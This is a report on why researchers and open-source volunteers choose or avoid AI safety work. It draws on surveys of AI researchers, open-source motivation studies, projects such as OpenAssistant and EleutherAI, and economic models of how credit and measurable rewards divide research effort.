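People who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. Portfolio reports that, for the latest edition, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10 per cent, some of which it removed because the people should not have been invited. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues from which AI Impacts took its names.

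AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which mainly covers the 2023 survey, gives several reasons to think this bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the extinction figure, but weaker evidence about the 72 per cent, which comes from a different question in a later year with a lower response rate.

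Even if the 72 per cent is accurate, nearly everyone who wanted more safety research could have got it without changing subject. By the LessWrong team's count, safety made up 4.2 per cent of conference papers in 2024, so doubling its share would have required about one in 23 of the other papers to be about safety instead. The share did roughly double by 2026, but nobody has linked the survey answers to the respondents' later papers, so it is not known whether the people who asked for more safety research were the ones who did it.

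Many researchers who wanted more safety research did not prefer slower AI development. When AI Impacts asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Since 72 per cent wanted more safety research, at least 38 per cent must have wanted it without preferring slower development. People with these views can work on making AI more capable without seeing a conflict with their support for safety research.

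The way a question is asked changes how much concern people express. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. But when another survey, described in Portfolio, let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about other things from day to day. The worries people raise unprompted may be a better guide to what they will work on, though the larger survey used a different sample and, according to AI Impacts, had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

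### Interest in working on alignment

Vael Gates asked researchers about their personal interest, which the large surveys mostly left out. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, for 40 to 60 minutes each. As Gates explains in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the interviewer presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and then discussed the researcher's reactions. The interviewer also asked whether the researcher was interested in doing alignment research. The *AI Risk Discussions* website has 83 of the transcripts.

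Gates reported during the project that most of these researchers had thought little about AI more than fifty years ahead and had not heard of AI alignment. This is a simpler reason for not working on a problem than the usual ones, since a researcher must know that a problem exists before she can find it dull or decide that it would harm her career. An interview or an introductory talk could remove this obstacle, but giving the problem a quick score or persuading a hiring committee to reward work on it would take much more.

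Five to six months later, 51 per cent said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If the effect was real, it is large for a conversation of less than an hour. But the researchers were answering the person who had tried to persuade them, or that person's project, and some may have wanted to be polite. A researcher can also change her mind about AI risk without changing what she works on. Gates later tried to find out which kinds of people were most likely to become interested in alignment, but described the process as messy and gave up on publishing the working, so those conclusions are best treated as informed opinion.

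The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI researchers today are much more likely to know that people worry about the technology. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, safety research should have grown as the subject became well known. It did grow, which is consistent with Gates's finding, but the growth may also have come from the jobs, funding and language models anyone could study that became available over the same period.

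### Signing a letter, staying and leaving

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their signatures are good evidence of concern inside the companies, especially since some signatories may have worried about how their employers would react. But signing takes a few minutes, and signatories can go on making models more capable. To find out whether signing was associated with a change in work, researchers would have to compare what signatories worked on before and after July with what similar colleagues who hadn't signed worked on.

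Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had quit. Coxon warned that the industry had not grasped what was at stake in its rush toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Giving up a job at a leading company is a much more convincing sign of belief than a signature, but this is one person's decision, and leaving an employer is different from moving to a neglected problem.

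SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews, published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish said he had left Anthropic because AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her on the question of marketing because an AI company paid her salary.

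Phuong's advice applies to most explanations people give for their own careers. Nanda may be right about why he stays, but someone who stayed for the salary or the interesting problems would have good reason to give the same explanation, and might believe it. The interviews also can't show how common his reasoning is. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that members of safety teams were over-represented, and that only 12 of the 22 recorded interviews had been published. People who work on capabilities and feel no need to explain themselves are unlikely to appear in such a series.

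### Why people say they work on capabilities

Capabilities researchers sometimes discuss their reasons informally. In one forum discussion, a participant described what motivated the people they knew in the field. Some worked on capabilities because the technical problems were fun, some had always dreamed of trying a particular idea, and others liked the thought of millions of people using something they had helped make. A few expected glory from a big discovery. This is one person's impression, and the replies are also individual opinions.

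The same participant described people whose opinions about international politics seemed to have little influence on their choice of work. Among those who thought countries would never agree to limit AI, some concluded that they had to build it before somebody worse did, and others that they had to make it safe before it was too late. People who thought an agreement was possible also worked on both capabilities and safety. If this is accurate, a researcher who says she works on capabilities because cooperation is hopeless has given at most part of the explanation. She might differ from her safety colleagues in some other belief, or might have chosen the work first because she enjoyed it, was good at it or had a job offer.

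One participant argued in reply that most of the reasons on the list came down to status and power, since anyone who only wanted hard technical problems could do mathematics. Another thought that people wanted to work with very able colleagues on a historic project, and to gain money and fame from it. A third said that whether a problem seems interesting often depends on the possible reward and on what other people think of it, and that without these, machine learning would be no more interesting than many other subjects that mix theory and experiment. If this is right, interest and reward are partly the same thing, and a survey that asks people to rank them separately will be less informative than it seems.

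The first participant disagreed from experience, saying that different technical problems suit different people. This participant usually enjoyed problems in capabilities research more than those in mathematics, and found it fun in itself to write kernels (small programs that make a graphics processor run quickly) or make one change after another to improve a training score. As evidence, the participant mentioned having done machine learning long before it was fashionable, without pay or hope of an impressive result, and often without showing the work to anybody. Nobody can check this recollection, but it describes what the participant did as well as why, and most of the usual rewards were missing.

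## Volunteers in open-source AI projects

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Contributors usually pick their own tasks, so they have more freedom to choose than people do in most of the work described so far. Not all of them are volunteers, since many employers pay for contributions. But people paid to work on one project often work on others for free. Researchers have been asking both paid and unpaid contributors about their motives for more than twenty years.

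### Reasons for starting and for staying

For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues surveyed 242 contributors to projects ranging from the Linux kernel to the machine-learning library TensorFlow in the summer of 2020. Sixty-one per cent earned nothing from the work, and the median contributor spent five hours a week on it.

Gerosa and colleagues first asked people two open questions, why they had started contributing and why they continued, and then showed them a list of 21 possible reasons. When shown the list, 93 per cent agreed that they contributed to improve their skills, and about nine in ten agreed with the statements about fun. But in answer to the open questions, only 9 per cent gave fun as a reason for starting and 19 per cent as a reason for continuing.

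| Reason, in contributors' own words | For starting | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the software themselves | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Helping others | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Giving something back for software they use | 12.9% | 18.0% |
| Belief in open source | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Career | 4.1% | 6.9% |
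| Liking the people | 3.2% | 8.8% |

Gerosa and colleagues conclude that contributing often turns extrinsic motives into intrinsic ones. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because people gave more reasons for continuing (347) than for starting (about 280), which raised most of the figures in the last column. As a share of all the reasons given, fun still rose from 7 to 12 per cent, but learning fell from 16 to 14 per cent and pay hardly changed. People also reported their reasons for starting from memory. The median contributor had eight years' experience, and after that long someone may remember what she first fixed better than whether she enjoyed it.

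The most common reason volunteers started contributing was that they needed the software. This motive probably brings few volunteers to AI safety. Users who can code may fix the missing features and slow programs they come across. They are less likely to come across the failures that safety researchers study, many of which involve systems that nobody has built yet or models that only a company's own staff can inspect.

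Newcomers and veterans gave different reasons for continuing. Compared with people who had at least fifteen years' experience, those with at most three had 2.5 times the odds of mentioning fun, 5.5 times the odds of mentioning learning and ten times the odds of mentioning a career. The veterans were more likely to mention helping others and pay. Interesting work that teaches people something may therefore matter more to a project that needs new people than to one that only needs to keep the people it has.

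### Time spent on security

Gerosa and colleagues asked why people contribute, but not which tasks they avoid. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and a Harvard laboratory did ask about tasks in a larger survey the same year. They wanted to know how to get more work done on security. According to the Linux Foundation's *FOSS Contributor Survey 2020*, they sent the questionnaire to contributors to the most widely used free and open-source software (FOSS) projects and invited anyone else who contributed. In the Japanese edition of the report, *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート (2020年度版)*, Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 1,196 people, of whom 603 finished the questionnaire. Three quarters had full-time jobs and 52 per cent were paid for at least some of their open-source work.

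Respondents to the survey by Nagle and colleagues spent an average of 2.27 per cent of their contribution time responding to security issues, and ideally would have spent 0.06 of a percentage point more. For someone who contributes ten hours a week, that is about 14 minutes on security and a wish to spend 22 seconds more. The report's Japanese translators point out that its appendix gives different figures, 2.83 per cent and 0.43 points, which would mean 17 minutes and a little over two and a half minutes more. Both sets of figures support the Linux Foundation's (2020) statement that contributors had "little desire" to increase the time.

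Respondents wanted to spend more time on new code and ideas for new features, and less on upkeep, administration and writing up bugs. Some explained their dislike of security in the comments. Acunetix, which sells security tools, quotes two of these comments in English in *Why Developers Shun Security*. One respondent called security "a soul-withering chore", better left to lawyers and "process freaks", and another found it "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance".

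These people still wanted security work done, but by somebody else. When Nagle and colleagues asked what outside help would benefit their projects most, popular answers included fixes for bugs and security flaws, free security audits, and easy ways to add security tools to the automatic checks that run on new code. Most AI researchers want more safety research, and many of them may also want somebody else to do it. Documentation has a similar problem. In the Open Source Survey, 93 per cent of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, but 60 per cent of contributors rarely or never worked on it.

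The 2.27 per cent understates how much attention developers give to security, because it covers only time spent responding to security issues. A programmer who takes care to write safe code would probably report those hours as new code. The average change that respondents wanted in their time on security was close to zero, but this could hide a minority who want to do much more and another who want to do less. Part of the dislike may come from not knowing how to do the work, since 86 per cent of respondents had formal training in software development but only 40 per cent had any in writing secure software.

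Nagle and colleagues doubted that offering contributors money for security work would change much. Respondents put pay among their bottom three motives more often than any other motive, and even those who were paid ranked it near the bottom. But most respondents already had a salary, so the ranking is weak evidence of what they would do without one. Nagle and colleagues recommended reducing the burden of security work instead, for example by paying outsiders for audits that come with ready-made fixes. They also suggested adding more security tools to projects' automatic checks, to give developers quick feedback where they may now get none until an attack.

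The survey by Nagle and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that these contributors think of themselves as working for credit. When ranking ten motives, respondents put recognition from like-minded peers in the top three only 38 times and in the bottom three 216 times. They put needing a feature or fix in the top three 278 times. Yet 56 per cent said that open-source work had been at least somewhat important in getting their current job. People may be reluctant to say that they work for recognition, or they may enjoy its benefits without having sought them.

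### How far security resembles AI safety

Success in security work and AI safety work usually means that nothing happens. A developer who adds a feature can watch people use it, but one who closes a security hole rarely learns whether anyone would have attacked it. Nagle and colleagues make a similar point about rewriting old code in a safer programming language, which takes a lot of work and gives users nothing new to see. Much of the benefit also goes to strangers. If a widely used library has a flaw, most of the people it harms will never have heard of the volunteer who could have fixed it.

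Security work and AI safety research are less alike in how they can be tested. Someone who reports a security flaw can often demonstrate an attack that exploits it, and the developer can write a fix and run the attack again. Whole classes of flaws also have known remedies. Microsoft reported that about 70 per cent of its security bugs from 2006 to 2018 came from mistakes in handling memory, and most modern programming languages prevent the main kinds of these mistakes. Our hobbyist's supervision question has no comparable test. Judged by feedback time, much AI safety research should be even less attractive than the work these developers avoided.

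In one respect, AI safety research should be more attractive than security work was to the survey's respondents, who had joined their projects to build something else and had security as an extra duty. Safety researchers have mostly chosen safety as their subject, and many find it absorbing. Their closest equivalents in software are the security researchers who look for ways to break into systems, which many hobbyists enjoy doing. The survey's findings therefore apply best to programmers whose managers or users ask them to add tests and safeguards to an AI product they are building, and less well to someone deciding whether to study deception in language models.

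Doubt about the risk is also less likely to explain why contributors avoid security work than why they avoid AI safety work. Hardly any developer doubts that criminals exploit software flaws, so a contributor who avoids security work is probably avoiding the task itself.

### Motives in open language model projects

There is less evidence about contributors to AI projects. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released large language models for others to use and modify. The projects belonged to volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia.

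The developers' motives included giving more people access to AI, promoting open science, building an AI industry in their own region and making models for neglected languages. Developers with the last motive deliberately chose a neglected problem. A person whose language commercial models handle badly has the same reason to act as a programmer who needs a missing feature.

With about one interview per project, however, it is hard to separate a person's motives from those of the organisation, and the two can differ a good deal. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company released its Llama models because wider use would help make them better. A volunteer who improves a Llama model may have no interest in Meta's strategy.

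Linåker and colleagues also describe who is able to take part. A small, selected group carries out the early stages of building a language model, and wider participation comes mostly after the release, when people adapt the finished model. Who joins depends partly on how much expertise a task requires and how easily it can be split into separate pieces. The largest exception is the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 66 countries helped develop a model called BLOOM from the beginning. The project used a French supercomputer at subsidised rates, and its contributors' motives included learning skills and publishing research.

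According to studies that Linåker and colleagues reviewed, developers on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tend to crowd around a new model when it appears and then move on to the next one. Most maintenance of models aims to improve performance, whereas maintainers of ordinary software spend more of their time fixing bugs and adding features. Both patterns are consistent with a preference for novelty and rising scores, though developers may also move on because a newer model is often better to work with.

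### OpenAssistant and the appeal of data work

The OpenAssistant project is a useful test because it asked volunteers to do work that many people consider dull. Its organisers wanted to build a chatbot like ChatGPT that anyone could use and study. To shape its behaviour after initial training, they needed examples of good conversations and human judgements of which answers were better. Companies usually pay for such data and keep it private. Practitioners interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues had found this kind of data work unrewarding.

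*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. They produced most of a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings.

The organisers split each conversation into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening question, answer someone else's question in the role of the assistant, write a follow-up, label a message for quality or rank several answers to the same question. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the website assign one based on what the project needed most. Every task earned points, and harder tasks earned more. Many of the points for an answer came later, when other volunteers rated it well. Points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

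The project gave volunteers most of what data work usually lacks, including feedback from other people's ratings and credit on the leaderboards. To start, they needed only a web browser, a language they could write in and some free time.

Kilcher and colleagues also surveyed volunteers and had 270 answers when they published.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was clear what to do and how to contribute | 80.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
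| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62.2% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41.5% | 37.0% | 21.5% |
| Overall, I'm glad I contributed | 95.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

OpenAssistant was the first community project that 111 of the 270 respondents (41 per cent) had contributed to. Of all respondents, 95.6 per cent were glad to have contributed, but only 62.2 per cent found the tasks enjoyable. At least a third were therefore glad to have contributed without saying that they enjoyed the work. They may have valued the result, the company of other volunteers or the feeling of taking part in something important in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

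Volunteers wrote so many opening questions that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which conversations to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consisted of a single question still waiting in that lottery. Writing a question takes a minute and needs no research, while a good answer may take half an hour of reading. Yet many volunteers told the organisers that answering was the most enjoyable task, because the topics were so varied. The oversupply of questions therefore suggests that effort limited volunteers' choices as much as interest did.

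Nobody can tell from this how much the points and leaderboards mattered, because every volunteer had them. To find out, the organisers would have had to withhold them from a random group, as researchers have done in experiments on volunteers elsewhere. Publicity must have helped too. Spanish had an unusually large share of the messages because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project.

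Kilcher and colleagues presented the OpenAssistant data as a contribution to alignment research, and their guidelines asked for polite, accurate and safety-conscious answers. But a volunteer could have joined just to get a free chatbot. The project is good evidence that thousands of people will do repetitive data work if it is easy to start and they can see their progress, but much weaker evidence that they will do it for the sake of safety.

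### People who left or never joined

All of these surveys reached people who were still contributing or had at least stayed in touch, which probably makes open-source work look more satisfying than it is. The 270 OpenAssistant respondents were about 2 per cent of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues recruited them through an announcement on the chat service Discord, and say that active contributors were more likely to see it and reply. Volunteers who lost interest after labelling a few messages were unlikely to be surveyed.

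Gerosa and colleagues also acknowledge that people who gave up may have had different motives. This bias affects their comparison of newcomers and veterans more than their table of reasons for starting and continuing. Suppose that 50 people join a project for fun and 50 to help others, that nobody's motives change, and that after fifteen years 10 of the first group and 40 of the second remain. A survey would then find that 80 per cent of veterans contribute to help others, compared with half of newcomers, and it would look as if experience had made people more generous. The table avoids this problem because the same people answered both questions, but it still leaves out everyone who started for fun and quit when they no longer enjoyed it.

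Many of those who stay have thought about leaving. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*, 59 per cent of the maintainers (the people with the final say over a project's code) in a survey by the company Tidelift had considered quitting. Contributors who do leave often mention other commitments at work or at home. That may not be the full explanation, since lack of time is a respectable reason to give and people tend to find time for things they enjoy.

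Surveys of contributors leave out the people who never joined, which is their most serious omission for studying neglected problems. A programmer who looks at an important project, decides that it would be tedious and spends the evening on something else won't appear in any of them. The histories of particular projects help a little, since they show how many people joined when the work was easy to start and offered quick feedback and public credit.

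### EleutherAI, from copying GPT-3 to studying models

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on a Discord server. OpenAI had just described GPT-3, then the most capable language model, but had not released the model itself. The volunteers set out to make a copy that anyone could download.

The goal had strong task appeal. OpenAI had shown that it was possible and had published GPT-3's test scores, so the volunteers could compare their own models with a known target. They were also credited by name on the papers and the code. Joining the server cost nothing, though contributing much required skill and free time. Companies donated the computing power, which no hobbyist could have paid for. One of the group's first products was the Pile, a very large collection of text for training models. Volunteers willingly did this data work as part of an exciting project.

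EleutherAI's volunteers never made a full copy of GPT-3. The largest model they trained in this effort, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion. By then other organisations were also releasing large models, and EleutherAI moved toward interpretability, alignment and model testing. In 2023 it became a non-profit institute and released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes with copies saved at many points during training, so researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. OpenAssistant used one of the Pythia models as a starting point for its chatbots.

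Several of EleutherAI's founders were already worried about advanced AI when the group set out to copy GPT-3. One of them, Connor Leahy, argued in 2021 that releasing large models would let safety researchers outside the big companies study them. For people like him, the copy was partly a means to safety research from the start. Others may have come for an attractive capabilities project and stayed for safety. Linåker and colleagues report that the group has described its own motives as transparency, academic freedom and public benefit, which fit both capabilities and safety work.

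EleutherAI's early work made later safety research easier to enter. Volunteers who wanted to study the inner workings of a language model in 2019 had few good ones to choose from, but by 2023 they could download Pythia and run the smaller versions on a home computer. EleutherAI's releases also helped people who wanted to make models more capable, and it is hard to say which group gained more.

### The nanoGPT speedrun and what it leaves out

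The nanoGPT speedrun gave even quicker feedback, and each run cost less than a dollar. Successful entrants got a place in the record table and could hope for more lasting recognition, like that given to the Muon optimizer when the makers of larger models adopted it.

Despite the speedrun's fast feedback and cheap runs, METR counted only 36 contributors to its records in almost two years, while OpenAssistant attracted more than 13,500 volunteers in a matter of months. The comparison understates participation in the speedrun, because its table omits everyone who tried and failed, whereas OpenAssistant counted anyone who completed a task. But the difference is so large that the skill required must explain much of it. Almost anyone can judge which of two answers is more helpful, but few people can improve a program that dozens of experts have already tuned. As record times have fallen, contributing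 has become harder, even though each run has become cheaper.

The speedrun's rules also determine which work gets credit. The ban on changing the training text keeps the contest fair, since otherwise someone could win by finding text that resembles the test. It also means that people can set records by improving the model but not by preparing better data, however useful that might be elsewhere. The organiser did not object to data work and only wanted runs that people could compare.

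### The Open LLM Leaderboard and why Hugging Face closed it

Hugging Face ran the most popular of these contests, the Open LLM (large language model) Leaderboard. It opened in 2023 and ranked openly available models by their scores on a set of standard tests, using software from EleutherAI that gives every model the same questions. Hugging Face ran the tests on its own computers for free, so entrants only had to upload a model and wait for the score.

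Taking part was much easier than in the speedrun. Entrants could fine-tune a model that a large company had released, training it a little further on extra examples. Some did no training and merged two existing models by averaging their parameters. A good result put an unknown hobbyist's model on the same public list as those of well-funded companies. In under two years, Hugging Face tested more than 13,000 models. Unlike in the prize contests that funders have organised, nobody won money, so the score and the attention were apparently enough to motivate entrants.

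A high ranking did not guarantee a useful model. OpenAssistant's results, from a different set of tests, show how a single score could mislead volunteers into thinking they had overtaken ChatGPT. One of Kilcher and colleagues' models beat the version of ChatGPT then available on a ranking of chat answers, by 1192 points to 1110, but scored 0.09 on a programming test where ChatGPT scored 0.72. The researchers thought that automatic tests might be unsuitable for judging language models, or that different data produce different abilities.

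People who compete on a fixed test also learn its peculiarities. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in June 2024, because many models had come close to the top scores and some showed signs of having trained on the test questions. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025 because the tests were becoming obsolete as models gained new abilities, and it worried that the ranking would encourage people to keep improving scores that no longer mattered.

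Hugging Face's records showed that volunteers were still submitting models to its leaderboard. Fast scores and public ranks had drawn thousands of entries toward whatever the tests measured, and would presumably have kept doing so after the tests stopped being a good guide to useful work. A leaderboard for a neglected safety problem might attract volunteers in the same way, but its organisers would have to find a score worth improving and replace it when it stopped measuring real progress.

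## Models of why individual choices neglect useful problems

A useful problem can attract too few researchers even when everyone in the field chooses sensibly. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how this could happen, though most of the models were not designed with AI in mind. Some of the models' assumptions hold less well for a problem that has no score, such as our programmer's supervision question.

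### Credit for the first discoverer

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it. If guessing was the only method that would have worked, they never find the structure. The community would have done better to split its chemists between the two methods.

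Kitcher suggested that selfish chemists might do this without being told to. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize and, if a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is then the chance that her method works, divided by the number of people using it.

Say there are 30 chemists, and that with plenty of people the X-ray method has a 60 per cent chance of working and guesswork 30 per cent. (Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that they never both work.) With only n people, the chance is lower:

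p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance with unlimited people and k sets how quickly extra people help. I take k as 0.5 here.

 If all 30 use X-rays, each has a 2 per cent chance of the prize, while a single chemist who switched to guesswork would have 12 per cent. Others would follow her until there were 20 on X-rays and 10 on guesswork, with 3 per cent each, and nobody could gain by moving. In general, the number who settle on the better method is close to

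n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂),

where N is the number of chemists and p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited people. The community's chance of finding the structure rises from 60 to 90 per cent, about as high as any division could make it.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this rule divides researchers efficiently among projects when a second success adds little to the first, as is common in science, even though it looks harsh on someone who finishes a week late after years of good work.

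Selfish chemists don't always spread out across methods. Suppose guesswork needs nine people to reach its full 30 per cent chance of success, and one or two achieve very little. On an S-shaped curve Kitcher uses for such cases, a chemist who switched alone would have a 1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 2 per cent if she stayed. Two who switched together would have 1.9 per cent each, and three would have 2.6 per cent each. Everyone therefore stays put unless three move at once. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who changes method and takes the graduate students along. Someone entering a very small area of safety research may be in the lone chemist's position, with few colleagues to share code with and few reviewers who understand the work.

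Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but researchers might never agree that somebody had answered the supervision question. If nobody can win the prize, a researcher has no selfish reason to leave the crowd for a problem with fewer rivals. The priority rule should therefore draw few researchers to problems without a score. This prediction would fail if colleagues gave enough credit for posing a good question or making a persuasive argument, as they sometimes do.

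Even when problems have clear answers, people may divide among them in the wrong proportions. Kitcher's chemists all compete for one prize, whereas solving different AI problems brings different amounts of credit. By the same lottery reasoning, if two problems are equally likely to be solved with a given effort but one brings four times the credit, it will attract about four times as many people, regardless of which matters more to the world. Kitcher adds that people may not move between fields because retraining is difficult.

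Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the first discoverer reliably gets the credit. Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell became known for finding it again in 1964. Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which two made the same discovery at once and the others credited whichever of them they heard about first. A discoverer won by convincing two thirds of the network. When one social group had entered the field earlier, its members won 42.3 per cent of contests against equally able latecomers and lost 16.7 per cent, with the rest tied. Rubin and Schneider argue that such differences can also move researchers away from the best division of labour, because people respond to the credit they expect.

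Variety can also come from sources other than sensible self-interest. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled communities that mixed mavericks with followers and found that the mavericks stimulated the followers to produce more. A few people who enjoy unpopular problems could therefore have a disproportionately large influence.

### Measured and unmeasured work

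Kitcher's chemists each choose one method, but most researchers divide their time among several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's work. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, and the teachers may respond by spending more time on basic skills and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

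A simplified version of their model shows why. Let x be a researcher's effort on a measured task, such as raising a benchmark score, and y her effort on an unmeasured one. She receives a reward r for each unit of measured work, and the unmeasured work is worth v per unit to her because she enjoys it or thinks it matters. The two together cost her

½x² + ½y² + cxy

in time and fatigue, where c, between 0 and 1, is how much each task gets in the way of the other. She does best when one more unit of either task is worth exactly what it costs her:

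r = x + cy and v = y + cx.

Solving these for y gives

y = (v − cr) / (1 − c²).

Because r has a minus sign, raising the reward for measured work reduces unmeasured work, even though the researcher values the unmeasured work as much as before. Suppose c is ½ and v is 3. With a reward of 3, she puts 2 units of effort into each task. If the reward rises to 4, she puts 3.33 units into the measured task and 1.33 into the other. Her unmeasured work falls by a third even though her total effort rises by a sixth.

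Each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by half a unit. The employer should therefore reward measured work only if a unit of it is worth more than half a unit of unmeasured work. Otherwise the employer should pay a fixed salary, or even discourage the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an employee whose fatigue depends only on her total hours. Any reward for the measured task makes her drop the unmeasured one completely. But they assumed that people like to do some work even without a reward for it, and on a fixed salary will divide those hours as the employer asks. A fixed salary is therefore best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

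Some evidence for this comes from business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which could sell through their own staff or through independent agents, who typically face stronger incentives. The best predictor that a company would use its own staff was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

For AI, the model implies that larger rewards for benchmark records and conference papers will draw time away from questions without a score, even if people still consider those questions just as important. The prediction fails if measured work makes unmeasured work easier (a negative c). If c is −½ in the example, raising the reward from 3 to 4 increases unmeasured effort from 6 to 6.67. EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 may have had this effect, since it gave volunteers skills and models that they later used for interpretability.

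Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can also protect unmeasured work by reducing the rewards for competing tasks, or by assigning measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI safety institute could do both by paying some staff a salary that doesn't depend on publications. But the institute doesn't control what their next employers will reward. Researchers are also unlikely to be as indifferent between tasks as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed. The practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed preferred model work to data work, and a fixed salary alone would not have changed that.

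Reviewers divide their effort too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, modelled authors who choose between research designed to be accepted and more exploratory work, and reviewers who choose between careful checking and superficial signs of quality. If y is now the share of superficial reviews, an author's gain from choosing the safer kind of research is

α + βy.

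If α is −1 and β is 2, exploratory work is rewarded more than safe work when fewer than half the reviews are superficial, and less when more than half are. Safe papers may also be quicker to produce, which leaves reviewers with more papers and less time for each. Under these conditions, a field can settle into either careful reviewing with exploratory work or superficial reviewing with safe work, depending on where it starts. Once superficial reviewing and safe work are the norm, an author who switches alone gets little reward, and a reviewer who switches alone has more work. Liu and colleagues find that temporary support for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it changed enough people's behaviour. They present the model as a warning and illustrate it with made-up values, so it doesn't show which situation AI conferences are in.

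### One known project and four hidden ones

Accurate information can also cause neglect. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which people crowd onto a fairly good project because they know what it is worth. The paper also tests this idea in a laboratory and on gene research.

In their example, five agents choose among five projects in each of two periods. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. The agents know these odds but not the value of any particular project. They choose in turn and can see which projects the others have picked. After each period, everyone learns the value of the chosen projects. Any number of agents can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

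A hidden project is worth, on average,

0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6.

If the agents know nothing else, all the projects look alike to them, so they lose nothing by choosing different ones. They explore all five in the first period and all take the best one in the second. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, and the chance that the best is worth 6 is 0.8⁵ − 0.7⁵ = 0.160. The best project is worth 0.672 × 15 + 0.160 × 6 = 11.04 on average, so each agent expects 3.6 in the first period and 11.04 in the second, for a total of 14.64.

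Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An agent who takes it twice gets 12. If she alone explores a hidden project, she expects 3.6 in the first period. In the second, she gets 15 if she found a project worth that much and otherwise takes the known project, so she expects 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, which is less than 12, so she doesn't explore. Since the others reason in the same way, all five take the known project twice and never find one worth 15.

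If they all explored the four hidden projects anyway, with two of them sharing a project, the chance of finding a 15 would be 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590. Their second-period payoff would average 0.590 × 15 + 0.410 × 6 = 11.31, bringing each total to 14.91.

| What the agents know and do | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
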